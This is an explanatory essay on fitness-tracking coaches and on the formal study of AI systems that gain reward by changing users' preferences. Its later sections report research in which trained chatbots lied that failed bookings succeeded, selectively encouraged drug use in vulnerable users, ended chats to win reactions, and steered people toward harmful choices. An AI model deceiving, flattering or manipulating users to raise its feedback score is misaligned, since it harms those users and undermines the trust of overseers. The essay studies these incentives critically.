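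He and colleagues then ran a four-week study of the videos with 31 people, 18 of whom had taken part in the first experiment. In the final week, the video group led the control group by 31 percentage points on wall-sits and 28 on crunches. Its improvement had slowed after about two weeks, but it kept its lead. The group's enjoyment, however, peaked between the fifth and seventh days and then fell back toward the control group's level. One participant whose interest had declined said that "treating it like a task totally dampened my enthusiasm".

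He and colleagues suggest that people had adopted the body in the video as a standard for themselves. Participants' wish to be like the person on screen kept growing, which fits this explanation but would also fit value capture. The questionnaires can't distinguish a welcome ambition from one that suits the person badly.

The study is small, and only 15 people finished it. He and colleagues assigned people to groups according to their physical condition, so the groups may have differed in other ways. In the control group, those who finished had been keener on the exercises at the start than those who dropped out. As He and colleagues point out, this makes the video group's lead in performance more impressive. But it may also have raised the control group's average enjoyment, making enjoyment harder to compare between the groups. Still, a coach that counted only crunches would have recorded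 a success in week four and missed the decline in enjoyment.

### From rewarding steps to rewarding commitment

The HeartSteps researchers are moving away from rewarding steps. Gazi and colleagues describe preparations for a fifth version that would instead reward a person's daily commitment to being active. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* (2024) sets out a plan to measure commitment with surveys over 36 weeks, with five decision points a day.

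This would include the user's own account in the reward, but the coach would have to ask for it. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) points out that in its simulation of HeartSteps, the algorithm can't identify commitment from the data it currently collects passively. Asking can also reduce engagement, so *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) treats sending a survey as an action that can have this effect.

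That paper compares three strategies on simulated users modeled on 42 HeartSteps participants. Asking every day worked best when the questions did no harm. When they did a little harm, never asking worked best, although an algorithm that learned when to ask was gaining faster later in the run. A coach may therefore do better on its own measure of success by not asking users how they feel.

Another version of HeartSteps aims to change those feelings. TrialX's *ADAPT Micro-Randomized Trial* describes a three-month pilot for 60 heart patients, which was recruiting in May 2026. Some of the app's suggestions are meant "to trigger positive feelings and associate them with being active", and some of its prompts draw attention to what makes activity rewarding in itself. If this works, people who have only exercised on medical advice might come to like exercise. The app would be partly responsible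 for that change, and the patients would probably be glad of it.

Gazi and colleagues say a HeartSteps reward could include people's feelings about physical activity. A coach with that reward would at least collect data on enjoyment, which the step-counting version lacks.

### Coaches that write about workouts

HeartSteps decides whether to send a suggestion. Coaches built on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, also interpret people's data for them. In October 2024 Strava, a fitness platform with over 180 million registered users, introduced Athlete Intelligence for paying subscribers. It writes a short summary of each workout, comparing measures such as pace, heart rate and elevation with the past month's. The summary appears automatically beneath the workout's basic numbers, so people may read it before deciding for themselves how the session went.

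These products differ in who sets the goal. Google's health coach lets users help set their targets. In the early HeartSteps trials, the researchers decided that more steps were better. Strava's summaries don't need an explicit goal, but a remark that a run was "slower than usual" suggests the runner should have gone faster.

In *Who Gets to Interpret the Workout?*, Shalawadi, Wester and colleagues (2026) studied how people reacted to Athlete Intelligence in its first six months. They collected 297 threads from Strava's forum on Reddit, with 5,692 comments by 2,611 people, and sorted the complaints and praise into four "tensions".

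The most basic problem was that the summaries interpreted numbers without context. Runners objected when a summary called an uphill run slow even though Strava had the elevation data. Athletes also complained that the summaries treated each workout in isolation. They wanted to hear about patterns they might miss, such as increasing their mileage too fast, and some already got such warnings from other devices.

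The other two tensions concerned the coach's manner. The summaries were relentlessly upbeat, and one person recovering from shoulder surgery was praised for the pace of a very limited outing. Another user complained that one of the few things they enjoyed now "ends with a lecture from a bot". The software also addressed everyone the same way. Experienced athletes often found this patronizing, but some beginners and isolated users liked it. One wrote, "No real humans comment on my activities, bot bro feels nice."

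Most of the commenters found that the summaries didn't match their experience of training. We can't infer much from this about Strava's subscribers in general, because people often go to such forums to complain, as Shalawadi and colleagues acknowledge. The comments also date from the feature's early months. A better model could easily take account of a hill, but the software also has no information about what a workout was for unless the athlete explains, and that would be harder to fix.

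Shalawadi and colleagues cite a study of GPTCoach, a research prototype of a conversational fitness assistant. Users valued its structure but found its advice impersonal when it didn't account for fatigue, injury or the purpose of their training. The walker's coach would have the same problem on Thursdays. It might produce an accurate and encouraging paragraph about a slow walk without any information that the walker was slow because of a good conversation.

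### Scores that interpret the body

Devices already interpret their wearers' data without a language model, by reducing it to a single readiness, recovery or stress score. People can check a step count by counting their steps, but they have no simple way to check a readiness score, because it combines several measurements into a judgment about how they are. Stress scores are similarly hard to check because they typically rely on heart rate and the variation between heartbeats, which illness, alcohol or excitement can also affect.

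Shalawadi and colleagues explain that researchers distinguish "integration", combining and transforming data, from "reflection", in which people work out what the data mean for their own goals. A readiness score is the product of integration, and it leaves the wearer less room for reflection. A low score is in effect advice to take it easy, and Whoop's daily recommendation makes that advice explicit.

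In *AI Solutionism and Digital Self-Tracking with Wearables*, Nolasco, Vargo and Kise (2025) argue that this kind of automation distances people from their own data. They draw on their research with users of the Oura ring, which tracks sleep. After a year of consistent wear, users said the ring had improved their sleep and habits, but its records showed no improvement in sleep. The users may have wanted to believe that the ring worked, or, as Nolasco and colleagues also suggest, they may have become more careful about sleep in ways that it did not detect.

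In interviews, long-term users complained that they learned nothing new from the ring or that its data contradicted how they felt. Some felt that work, school or social life left them unable to change anyway. Nolasco and colleagues go too far in saying there is no evidence that automated tracking encourages behavior change, since the trials of step counters provide some. But they found that users were pleased even though their sleep records showed no progress, which is almost the reverse of Etkin's finding about walking. Neither the record nor the user's satisfaction is a reliable measure of success by itself.

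### What a captured user's data would look like

Suppose that a number has taken over someone's judgment of their own exercise. Each system would probably record something like this:

| System | What the record would show | What might reveal the capture |
|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps, rewarding steps | Many steps, with or without suggestions | Frequent checks of the step count |
| HeartSteps, rewarding commitment | High commitment in the surveys | Little, unless the surveys also ask about enjoyment |
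| Strava's written summaries | Faster or harder workouts, and good ratings for the summaries | Fewer slow sessions, and notes that mention only numbers |
| Readiness scores | Exercise and rest that closely follow the score | Canceled plans, which the device doesn't see |

These are inferences from what each system collects, and none of the studies tested them. But a person who had come to love being active could produce nearly everything in the middle column.

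Commitment is the most surprising case, because rewarding it seems clearly better than rewarding steps. Someone who skips dinner with friends to reach a step goal is committed to being active and would sincerely say so in a survey, so the coach would receive a high reward, just as it would for someone who walks for pleasure.

Strava's users can rate a summary on a scale from "very helpful" to "offensive". A runner who has come to judge every run by pace might well find pace comparisons very helpful. A coach that learned from such ratings would have reason to provide more pace comparisons. Workout notes might be more revealing, since people use them to record why they went out and what happened. Shalawadi and colleagues recommend that AI coaches make more use of these notes.

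Asking users how they feel may not help much with readiness scores. The woman in Ibrahim and colleagues' study who checked her score against how she felt still had two sources of information. But if a wearer looks at the score before deciding how they feel, their answer partly repeats the score. If a coach used such answers to check its score, the two would agree, which might make an inaccurate score look accurate.

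HeartSteps should have the best chance of detecting a problem, because it randomizes its suggestions. But once a user walks a lot whether or not they are prompted, a suggestion adds little, so the algorithm would send fewer, which would look like successful coaching. The algorithm also doesn't need to identify why the person now walks so much, because Liao and colleagues designed it to estimate the effect of a suggestion correctly even when its model of unprompted walking is wrong or out of date.

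Someone fixated on steps would probably open the app more often to check the step graph. But *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning With Bagged Decision Times* treats more frequent viewing as a sign of better engagement, so the clearest sign of a fixation might count as evidence that the coach is working. HeartSteps randomizes its suggestions, but its users wear the tracker throughout, so researchers can't tell from its data how the counting itself has affected them.

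## When a system scores better by changing what people want

The HeartSteps algorithm might give someone a taste for walking, but mostly as a side effect of messages it sent for other reasons. A coaching algorithm that planned months ahead might do best by changing what people want, if people who wanted different things would give it higher scores.

When changing what people want raises a system's score, a better system will be better at causing that change. Changes that are only side effects can be just as large and harmful, but there is no particular reason to expect them to grow as the system gets better at its job.

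### A model of people who change

The standard mathematical model of a system that acts step by step is the Markov decision process. The world starts in some state, the system takes an action, the state changes, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change as well. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, has five parts:

- S is the set of states the world can be in. For the coach, a state might include the weather and the length of the current streak.
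- Θ is the set of conditions the person can be in. Each condition, θ, comes with its own way of scoring outcomes.
- A is the set of actions open to the system, such as displaying a streak or staying silent.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to state s′ and the person to condition θ′ when the system takes action a.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score that a person in condition θ gives to that step.

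Because of T, one action can change both the world and the person who scores it. A walker might give a fast, solitary walk a score of 1 now and 8 after months of keeping up streaks. The model doesn't specify which score should count, so the system's designer has to choose.

Recommender systems that plan ahead usually make this choice by default. People click on what they want at that moment, so a system that maximizes total clicks is in effect maximizing

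U = Σ R_θ(t)(s(t), a(t), s(t+1)), summed over steps t = 0 to H − 1.

Here θ(t) is the person's condition at step t, and H, the horizon, is the number of steps that count. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward, because the person scores each moment as they are at that moment. (A designer could instead let an earlier or later self do the scoring.)

To say that a system has influenced someone, we need something to compare with. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, under which the system does nothing at every step. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions, and it influences the person if

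P(θ(0), …, θ(H−1) | π) ≠ P(θ(0), …, θ(H−1) | inaction).

A policy π influences a person if their preferences are likely to develop differently under it than if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximizes it influences the person. If at least one of these policies leaves the person's preferences on their natural course, there is no influence incentive.

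This definition is broad enough to include some side effects. If an objective rewards a system only for acting at random, for example, the random behavior may still change people. The definition counts this as an influence incentive, even though the change earns the system no points. Under narrower definitions, an incentive exists only if controlling the person's preferences would affect the score. Carroll and colleagues chose the broad definition because they doubt that side effects are usually harmless.

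Deciding what counts as inaction can also be hard. A recommender has to show something, and in one example Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. For the walker, inaction could mean a coach that silently counts steps, or no coach at all. Because counting alone can change people, researchers could reach different conclusions about whether the coach has influenced anyone, depending on which baseline they use.

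### Ten weeks with the coach

Suppose the coach now asks the walker to rate each week from 0 to 10, and its objective is to maximize the total. If it leaves the walker alone, the walker rates every week 5. If it instead pushes streaks, with daily goals and warnings that a streak is about to end, the walker dislikes this and rates the first two weeks 1. By the third week, the walker has started to care about the streak and rates that week and every later one 8.

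Over H weeks, leaving the walker alone earns 5H. If H is at least 2, pushing earns 2 + 8(H − 2), or 8H − 14.

| Weeks that count | Leave the walker alone | Push streaks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 4 | 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 25 | 26 |
| 10 | 50 | 66 |

Pushing gives the higher total from week 5 on. The coach can select it just by comparing totals, even if nobody at the company intends manipulation and the coach has no concept of it.

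If the walker's preferences never changed, pushing would earn 1 point a week, or 10 over the ten weeks, and leaving the walker alone would score much higher. Pushing scores better only because it turns the walker into someone who likes streaks, so the influence is not a side effect.

The ratings are sincere, and the change may even be a good one. Carroll and colleagues show that the ratings are little help in judging this, using two stories with identical mathematics. In one, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who hates them until they turn him into a conspiracy theorist. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana to work out when she is tired and scrolling on the couch. She doesn't want nudges until one has energized her. Bob and Diana both rate the first intervention −100 and later ones +100, and at the outset both rate being left alone 10. Under real-time reward, intervening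 scores higher in both cases once three steps are counted. Few people would approve of what happens to Bob, but many would approve of what Diana's trainer does.

Adding up the ratings also assumes that an 8 from the walker after conversion is worth as much as an 8 from before. If it isn't, the coach can raise its total by changing how generously the walker grades. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a person at first scores being left alone 5 and being influenced 0. After the influence, the same person scores them 25 and 20. The person prefers being left alone by 5 points both before and after. But over ten steps, leaving the person alone earns 50 points, while influencing them for nine steps and leaving them alone on the last earns 185. An everyday version might be a coach so friendly that its users feel bad giving it low marks.

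### Why a long horizon favors influence

Carroll and colleagues prove that results like the walker's follow from a general pattern. Their theorem covers models with a finite number of states and actions that meet these conditions:

- The person has two possible reward functions and starts with the first.
- Each action has a certain outcome.
- The person moves to the second reward function only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach.
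- The person can never move back.

Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step in the long run. The theorem says that if

r̄(some policy, after the change) − r̄(best policy that never causes the change) > ε

for some positive number ε, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough.

This happens because the system loses points only while it is changing the person, but benefits from the change at every later step. The coach loses 4 points in each of the first two weeks of pushing, 8 in total, then gains 3 points a week. After three converted weeks it has gained 9, so pushing pulls ahead in week 5. A larger initial loss would only delay this. If the walker's misery during the conversion took 800 points off the coach's score, pushing would still come out ahead after 267 converted weeks, a little over five years.

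The hardest condition to accept is that people never change back. In He and colleagues' study of workout videos, enjoyment peaked within a week and then fell back, so a lasting change is far from certain. Suppose the walker rates only four weeks at 8 before the novelty wears off, and rates later weeks at 4. Pushing from the start then gives a higher total than leaving the walker alone only if the total covers five to nine weeks. At ten weeks the totals are equal, and after that pushing from the start gives the lower total.

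But a coach with a fixed end date could score higher by waiting to push the walker. In an 11-week program, it could leave the walker alone for five weeks, push for two and finish with the four good weeks. This would earn 59 points, compared with 55 for leaving the walker alone throughout. The walker would become disappointed after the program ended, too late to affect the score.

### Why a short horizon is no cure

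An obvious remedy is to make systems plan less far ahead. A coach that planned only four weeks ahead would not try to change what the walker wants, even if it made a new plan every week for ten years. A short planning horizon also rules out any influence that takes longer than that to work.

In Carroll and colleagues' example, a recommender can show a user news or clickbait. Clickbait scores higher at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned, and later recommendations then score lower. A system that optimizes only for the next click shows a trusting user clickbait, because the lost trust doesn't affect that click. If it plans at least two steps ahead and keeps replanning, it shows news. If it instead plans to a fixed end date, it shows news until the last step and then clickbait, just as the coach left its push until the end.

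YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon could make other kinds of influence worthwhile, such as building a habit that takes months to form. Carroll and colleagues present this as a possibility, and say researchers don't yet know whether real recommenders discover such harmful strategies. They also construct a model in which influence is worthwhile only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so designers can't assume that lengthening or shortening the horizon will remove every incentive to influence people.

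It can even be unclear how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, but it aimed for a long viewing session, and the length of a session also depends on later recommendations. Each time engineers retrain such a system on data from its previous version, it can get better at managing the whole session. Carroll and colleagues prove that, with accurate enough predictions, repeated retraining leads to the same behavior as planning ahead. Prediction errors and changes in what users do may weaken this effect in practice. Similarly, a coach that picked each day's message to maximize the predicted number of weeks before a user quits could end up acting as if it planned months ahead.

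Kanwal and Tran propose limiting influence directly. At each step, they measure the distance between a person's expected preferences with the system and those under a baseline. They cap the total distance at a budget, B, and also cap the shift in any single step.

In the walker's case, each week spent as a converted streak-lover could count as one unit of distance. Over a ten-week program, the coach earns 50 points if it leaves the walker alone and 42 + 3k points if it pushes and the walker spends k weeks converted. A budget of 2 units removes the incentive to push, since pushing would earn at most 48 points. With a budget of 3, the coach would wait until week 6 to start pushing and earn 51 points. The right budget depends on ratings that the designers wouldn't know in advance, and it would restrict a welcome change as much as an unwelcome one.

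### Systems that learned to win approval

Experiments can show that a system is able to influence people, or that its training gives it an incentive to. If researchers tell a system to change people's minds and it succeeds, they have shown that it is able to. To show an incentive, they have to reward something else, such as clicks or approval, and find that the system learns to influence people anyway.

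*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper by Carroll and three colleagues, did this with simulated users whose tastes shifted in response to recommendations. The table compares a recommender free to shift tastes with one that was penalized for doing so.

| Preferences used for scoring | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at each moment | 7.49 | 5.28 |
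| Users' initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The unrestricted system did clearly better on real-time reward, but its value was about zero when judged by the preferences users started with. Removing the penalty raised the real-time score and moved users away from what they had wanted, so real-time reward gave the system an incentive to change preferences. But the users were simulated, so the result depends on the researchers' assumptions about how tastes change.

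Language models raise the same concern. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warned that training a model on human feedback, without other constraints, likely gives it an incentive to win approval by any means. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this idea in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training small open models on positive and negative feedback from users played by other language models.

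One of their settings resembles the ten-week example. A simulated user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and then acts on the answer. Users who go ahead have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation higher. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users made the harmful choice. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic because it makes the harmful choice pleasant for everyone who tries it.

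In another setting, only 2% of users would reward a chatbot for encouraging problems such as drug use. The chatbot learned to recognize these users and encouraged them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Averaging over all users would have hidden the problem, much as it can hide a calorie app's effect on a vulnerable minority.

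The result closest to changing what someone wants came from an attempt to fix a booking assistant that had learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. When the researchers filtered harmful conversations out of its training data, it stopped lying and began to talk users out of the trip, which would keep them from complaining about not getting a ticket. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

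These models looked only one or two steps ahead. Training over as many as ten steps didn't increase the harm because it was too unstable. The experiments therefore don't test the theorem about long horizons, but they show that the behavior occurred even with a short one.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from real users. It describes training Meta's chatbot partly to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. The researchers randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The version trained with the most weight on these reactions received 28% more of them than the version trained with no weight on them, a rise from about 0.10% of replies to 0.13%. The gains were largest in role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

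The chatbot became more cheerful, and its score for helpfulness fell by 16%. Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and some of these came when the user had given no sign of leaving. The chatbot was responding to an incentive in real people's feedback, but Han and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone wanted different things afterward. Much of the gain may have come from finding replies that people already liked to reward.

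Ending conversations early seems unlikely to keep users, so it may be a short-horizon strategy like clickbait. Han and colleagues suggest that future systems could optimize for long-term retention, engagement and trust. That might discourage systems from ending conversations needlessly, but the longer horizon would also reward them for changing users in lasting ways.

Competition for an audience can have similar effects. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts that simulated audiences would prefer. In 18 of 20 comparisons with the untrained models, the trained ones produced more of a problem the researchers checked for, such as misrepresentation or disinformation. Some of the relative increases are small in absolute terms. The share of one model's sales pitches that were misleading rose by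 14%, from 2.28% to 2.60%. Disinformation in the other model's posts nearly tripled, from 1.66% to 4.79%.

El and Zou also asked real people which of two product descriptions would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, so training on a simulated audience produced text that worked somewhat better on a real one. Nobody told the models to mislead, so this again shows an incentive shaping messages, but it doesn't show a lasting change in what the audience wanted.

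### Systems that researchers set up to influence people

The clearest before-and-after measurements of preferences come from studies in which the researchers chose the influence themselves. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 233 people to talk with one of three AI agents, all based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants considered either purchases, including a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. In each scenario they rated one good option and three harmful ones, talked with the agent for at least ten turns and then rated the options again.

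One agent tried to help, a second had secret instructions to steer people toward a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instructions plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology. With the second agent, participants switched to a harmful option in 61% of the purchase scenarios, compared with 28% for the helpful agent (the study's abstract gives 62% and 36%). In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42% and 13%. Adding the list of tactics made little difference to how often people switched.

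This is good evidence that a model can shift people's ratings, but not that it has an incentive to. The hidden instructions awarded the agent 100 points for success, but the points were only words in a prompt, and Sabour and colleagues never trained the model on them. We also can't tell whether participants came to want something different or just believed something false about the options. The scenarios were hypothetical, and participants gave their second ratings right after the conversation, so the shifts may not have lasted.

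In the purchase scenarios, 87% of participants who talked with the second agent found it helpful, compared with 98% for the agent that was meant to help. This connects the study to the ones on training, because a company that trained on such ratings would have only a weak signal against the manipulation. If a manipulative agent were more charming, the ratings could easily favor it.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) studied people's desire for AI companionship, a preference that matters more directly to the companies that sell AI. The researchers altered a language model's internal activity to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. After talking with relationship-seeking versions, people reported stronger intentions to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 percentage points after adjusting for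 their earlier answers. The effect was largest at moderate settings.

People who felt more distress at being separated from the AI also had stronger intentions to seek companionship from one. This fits a cycle in which using a companion creates demand for more, though it is only a correlation. The researchers chose how relationship-seeking each version was, so they too showed only that an AI can change what people want, not that training rewards it for doing so. People who want an AI's company probably also come back more often, though intentions alone can't establish that. If they do, training a companion app on return visits would reward it for finding the moderate level of relationship-seeking by itself.

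## Letting an earlier, later or better-informed self judge the change

Someone who has come to want an AI's company may be glad of the change, even if the idea would once have appalled them. A designer who wants to permit good influence and prevent bad influence has to decide which of these opinions counts. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly asks which version of a person's moral judgments an AI system should follow if they shift over time.

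Real-time reward scores each week by the preferences the person has that week. Carroll and colleagues compare it with seven other objectives, most of which use a different self's preferences. In the ten-week coach example, the original walker gives a week of pushing a 1 and a week of being left alone a 5. The converted walker gives a week of pushing an 8 but would give a week of being left alone only a 2, because a week without a streak now feels wasted.

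| Whose ratings count | Objective | Pushing | Leaving alone | Coach's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each week's self, for that week | Real-time reward | 66 | 50 | Push |
| The self at the start | Initial reward | 10 | 50 | Leave alone |
| The self at the end | Final reward | 80 | 50 | Push |
| The self who would have developed without the coach | Natural-shift reward | 10 | 50 | Leave alone |
| One self that the designer picks | Privileged reward | 10 or 80 | 50 or 20 | Depends on the pick |
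| Each week's self, with no influence allowed | Constrained real-time reward | Ruled out | 50 | Leave alone |
| This week's self, for this week only | Myopic reward | 1 | 5 | Leave alone |
| Every self, each with a veto | Unambiguous desirability | 10 and 80 | 50 and 20 | Leave alone |

Under final reward, the coach's choice determines whether the score comes from a converted walker, who gives 80 points, or an unconverted one, who gives 50. The natural-shift figures assume that the walker's tastes would not have changed without the coach.

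### The earlier self

Initial reward looks safe because a system gains nothing by changing users so that they rate it more highly. Carroll and colleagues suggest that some ways of training AI could amount to using initial reward. A developer might learn a user's current preferences, treat them as fixed, and train a chatbot to satisfy them over long conversations. In their example, a therapy chatbot learns the preferences of a user called Charlie, who at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages those patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them.

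They call this "reward lock-in", and it can also preserve the effects of earlier influence. Suppose the walker already loves streaks when the coach arrives, perhaps because of a previous app. Pushing then scores 80 and leaving the walker alone scores 20, so the coach keeps pushing. If the walker began to drift back toward slow evenings with the neighbor, the coach would have a reason to prevent it. Asking again every few months might not help, since a converted walker would sincerely ask for more of the same.

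More surprisingly, initial reward can lead a system to move people away from the preferences it is meant to serve. The example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet, and he wanted this whether or not he would still want it later. The desire then faded, although he never decided that poetry mattered less. He asks whether the old desire still gives him a reason to write poems, and thinks most people would find that hard to believe. (Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, raises doubts about Parfit's case for ignoring desires we no longer care about.)

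Carroll and colleagues add an AI assistant to the story. In their version, Derek wants to be a poet even if it won't make him happy, and he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that maximizes initial reward urges him to become a poet and keeps him one, although as an unhappy poet he scores every further step at −10.

Parfit's view is more flexible than the initial reward objective. He discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values risk and strong emotions but expects to value security and status in twenty years. Parfit argues that the young man can't rationally give equal weight to ideals he now finds worthless. When our desires rest on judgments about what is worthwhile, we should give priority to the judgments we accept now. As the man ages, that priority shifts to his newer judgments, whereas initial reward always uses the values he held when young. A version that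 replanned at every step using the person's current preferences would be closer to Parfit's view. It would still urge Derek to become a poet, but would stop encouraging him once he was unhappy.

Parfit also considers people who expect their judgment to improve or decline. He says that if I predict a particular change of mind and believe it will be wiser, I have in effect already changed my mind. If I expect the change to be a corruption, I should give more weight to what I used to value. His example of decline is poets who make worse choices in each new edition of their own *Selected Poems*. The walker might see a love of streaks as an improvement or a corruption, and the weekly ratings don't record which.

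### Agreeing in advance

People can consent to a change without expecting to enjoy it. The walker might give a rating of 1 to every week in which the coach pushes for more and still sign up, hoping to become someone who loves a brisk walk. Alice did something similar when she told her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. A coach that collected only weekly ratings would miss this kind of consent.

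But people may not understand what they are agreeing to. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), argues that we can't assess some choices by imagining how they will turn out, because we have to go through the experience to learn what it is like. The experience may also change what we want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time, which can do both. Someone who agrees to such a change in advance doesn't know what it will be like and is judging it by preferences that it may change.

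Paul proposes that we can choose transformative experiences partly for what they reveal, including what it is like to live with our new preferences. In *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Rushton quotes a passage saying that even choices that make us worse off bring this kind of revelation. Revelation is a sensible reason to try an unfamiliar life, but it hardly distinguishes good changes from bad ones, since becoming a conspiracy theorist would be revealing too.

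Most uses of a step counter are much less dramatic than parenthood or a first love. The walker could try streaks for a fortnight before deciding, so that their consent is better informed. A short trial helps less with slow changes, such as those in Nguyen's Fitbit wearers, who realized only after years that they had forgotten why they started.

### The later self

Someone comfortable on the sofa on a cold night decides to go for a run because "I'll be glad I did it". *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) uses this case to introduce a pattern of reasoning that the philosopher Elizabeth Harman has examined. The reasoning seems reasonable in the runner's case. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein apply a similar standard to nudges, which are changes in how someone presents a choice, such as listing healthy food first on a menu. Under their "as judged by themselves" test, a nudge is legitimate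 if the person would approve of it afterward, given full information and clear thinking.

Final reward also relies on hindsight, but it doesn't require clear thinking. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to RLHF, in which people rate a chatbot's answer after reading it. By then, the chatbot may have flattered them or hidden something from them.

Hindsight has an advantage, because people learn from experience. But any conversion passes if it makes the person prefer the result. Final reward gives the coach even more reason to push than real-time reward does, because the converted walker looks back and rates the two miserable weeks at 8 as well. Pushing scores higher under real-time reward only from week 5, while under final reward it already does so in a three-week program, by 24 points to 15.

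Pettigrew retells a case from Harman's argument against this kind of reasoning. Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceives now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months to conceive, the risk disappears. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love her child so much that she wouldn't exchange them for any other. She will then be glad she didn't wait, but that is a bad reason not to wait.

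Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* that Thaler and Sunstein's test can also fail to give a unique answer for life-changing decisions, because people might be happy with either choice. The walker would likewise look back and endorse whatever the coach did, because the converted walker prefers pushing by 80 to 20 and the unconverted one prefers being left alone by 50 to 10.

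People are sometimes content because they no longer consider an alternative. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster examines adaptive preferences, which people form when they unintentionally adjust their wants to what they can get. The title refers to the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they must be sour. Suppose the neighbor can't keep up with the walker's new pace and stops coming. A few months later, the walker says that walking alone is better anyway. The walker may be sincere, but this is weak evidence that losing the neighbor's company did no harm.

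A system that maximizes final reward could raise that reward either by giving people what they want or by getting them used to doing without it. This is an inference from the objective, and it matters most for systems that control which options people see. But some adaptation is good, as when a runner with a bad knee takes up swimming and comes to prefer it.

### The self who would have developed without the coach

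Natural-shift reward accounts for changes in people's preferences, but only changes that would have happened without the system. If Charlie would have begun to question his unhealthy thoughts in the spring without the chatbot, its behavior from then on is scored by the standards he would have had.

This can affect when a coach acts as well as what it does. Suppose the walker would have come to love streaks by week 6 anyway. The best plan is then to leave the walker alone for the first five weeks, while this change happens on its own, and push for the next five. This plan earns 65 points, compared with 45 for pushing throughout and 35 for leaving the walker alone throughout.

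The drawback is that the system gets no credit for improving on what would have happened without it. If Charlie would never have questioned his thoughts on his own, the chatbot has an incentive to keep encouraging them, even though he may have come to it for help. Natural development can also include bad influences, since advertisers, friends and other apps all contribute to it, and a designer can only estimate how a person would have developed.

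Natural-shift reward doesn't always prevent influence. Left alone, Derek would remain ambitious, so his ambitious self judges the outcome. The assistant still urges him to take up poetry, even though the self who approves of the plan is not the one who would live as a poet.

Constrained real-time reward lets the system raise people's ratings only in ways that leave their preferences developing exactly as they would have without it. In all five small examples that Carroll and colleagues work through, the system's best policy under this rule is to do nothing or stick to the default. If we applied the rule strictly to a step counter, it might even prohibit showing the wearer a step total, since Etkin found that seeing one can make walking less enjoyable.

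Myopic reward counts only the current time step, so it has the weaknesses of any short horizon, such as favoring clickbait. The coach would also keep pushing a walker who already loved streaks.

### The ideal self and the self one wants to be

Perhaps a change in preferences should be judged by a wiser self, even one who may never exist. Privileged reward scores everything by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct. Carroll and colleagues connect it with ideal observer theory, in which the right evaluation is the one an impartial, fully informed person would make. They also connect it with Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Designers cannot consult such a person, who in Roderick Firth's version of ideal observer theory must be omniscient.

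Even modest idealizing requires a position on what is rational. Thaler and Sunstein's test uses the judgment of an imagined version of the person without irrational habits of thought, and Pettigrew shows how much the result depends on what counts as irrational. Suppose someone pays £140 a month into a pension, and a nudge would raise this to £200. They prefer £140 because they care little about their retired self. If that attitude is irrational, the idealized person wouldn't share it and would probably approve of the nudge, but if it is merely unusual, they might not. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether it is irrational. Pettigrew thinks the nudger should nearly always go by the person's own idea of what is rational.

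The walker's ideal self is just as hard to specify. Better information could show the walker how much an extra 2,000 steps would help the heart, but not whether those steps are worth more than a slow evening with the neighbor.

People also have meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. A smoker can crave a cigarette and wish they didn't, and someone on the sofa can wish they wanted to go for a walk. Carroll and colleagues' model can represent such wishes only indirectly, and they suggest letting people score a change from one set of preferences to another.

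This could reverse the result for initial reward. Suppose the original walker dislikes being pushed but would give 50 points, once, for becoming someone who loves brisk walks. Pushing then scores 60 instead of 10, which beats the 50 for leaving the walker alone. Any bonus above 40 would be enough. The coach would then be acting on a wish the walker had before the coach influenced them, which seems a much better justification than the converted walker's approval.

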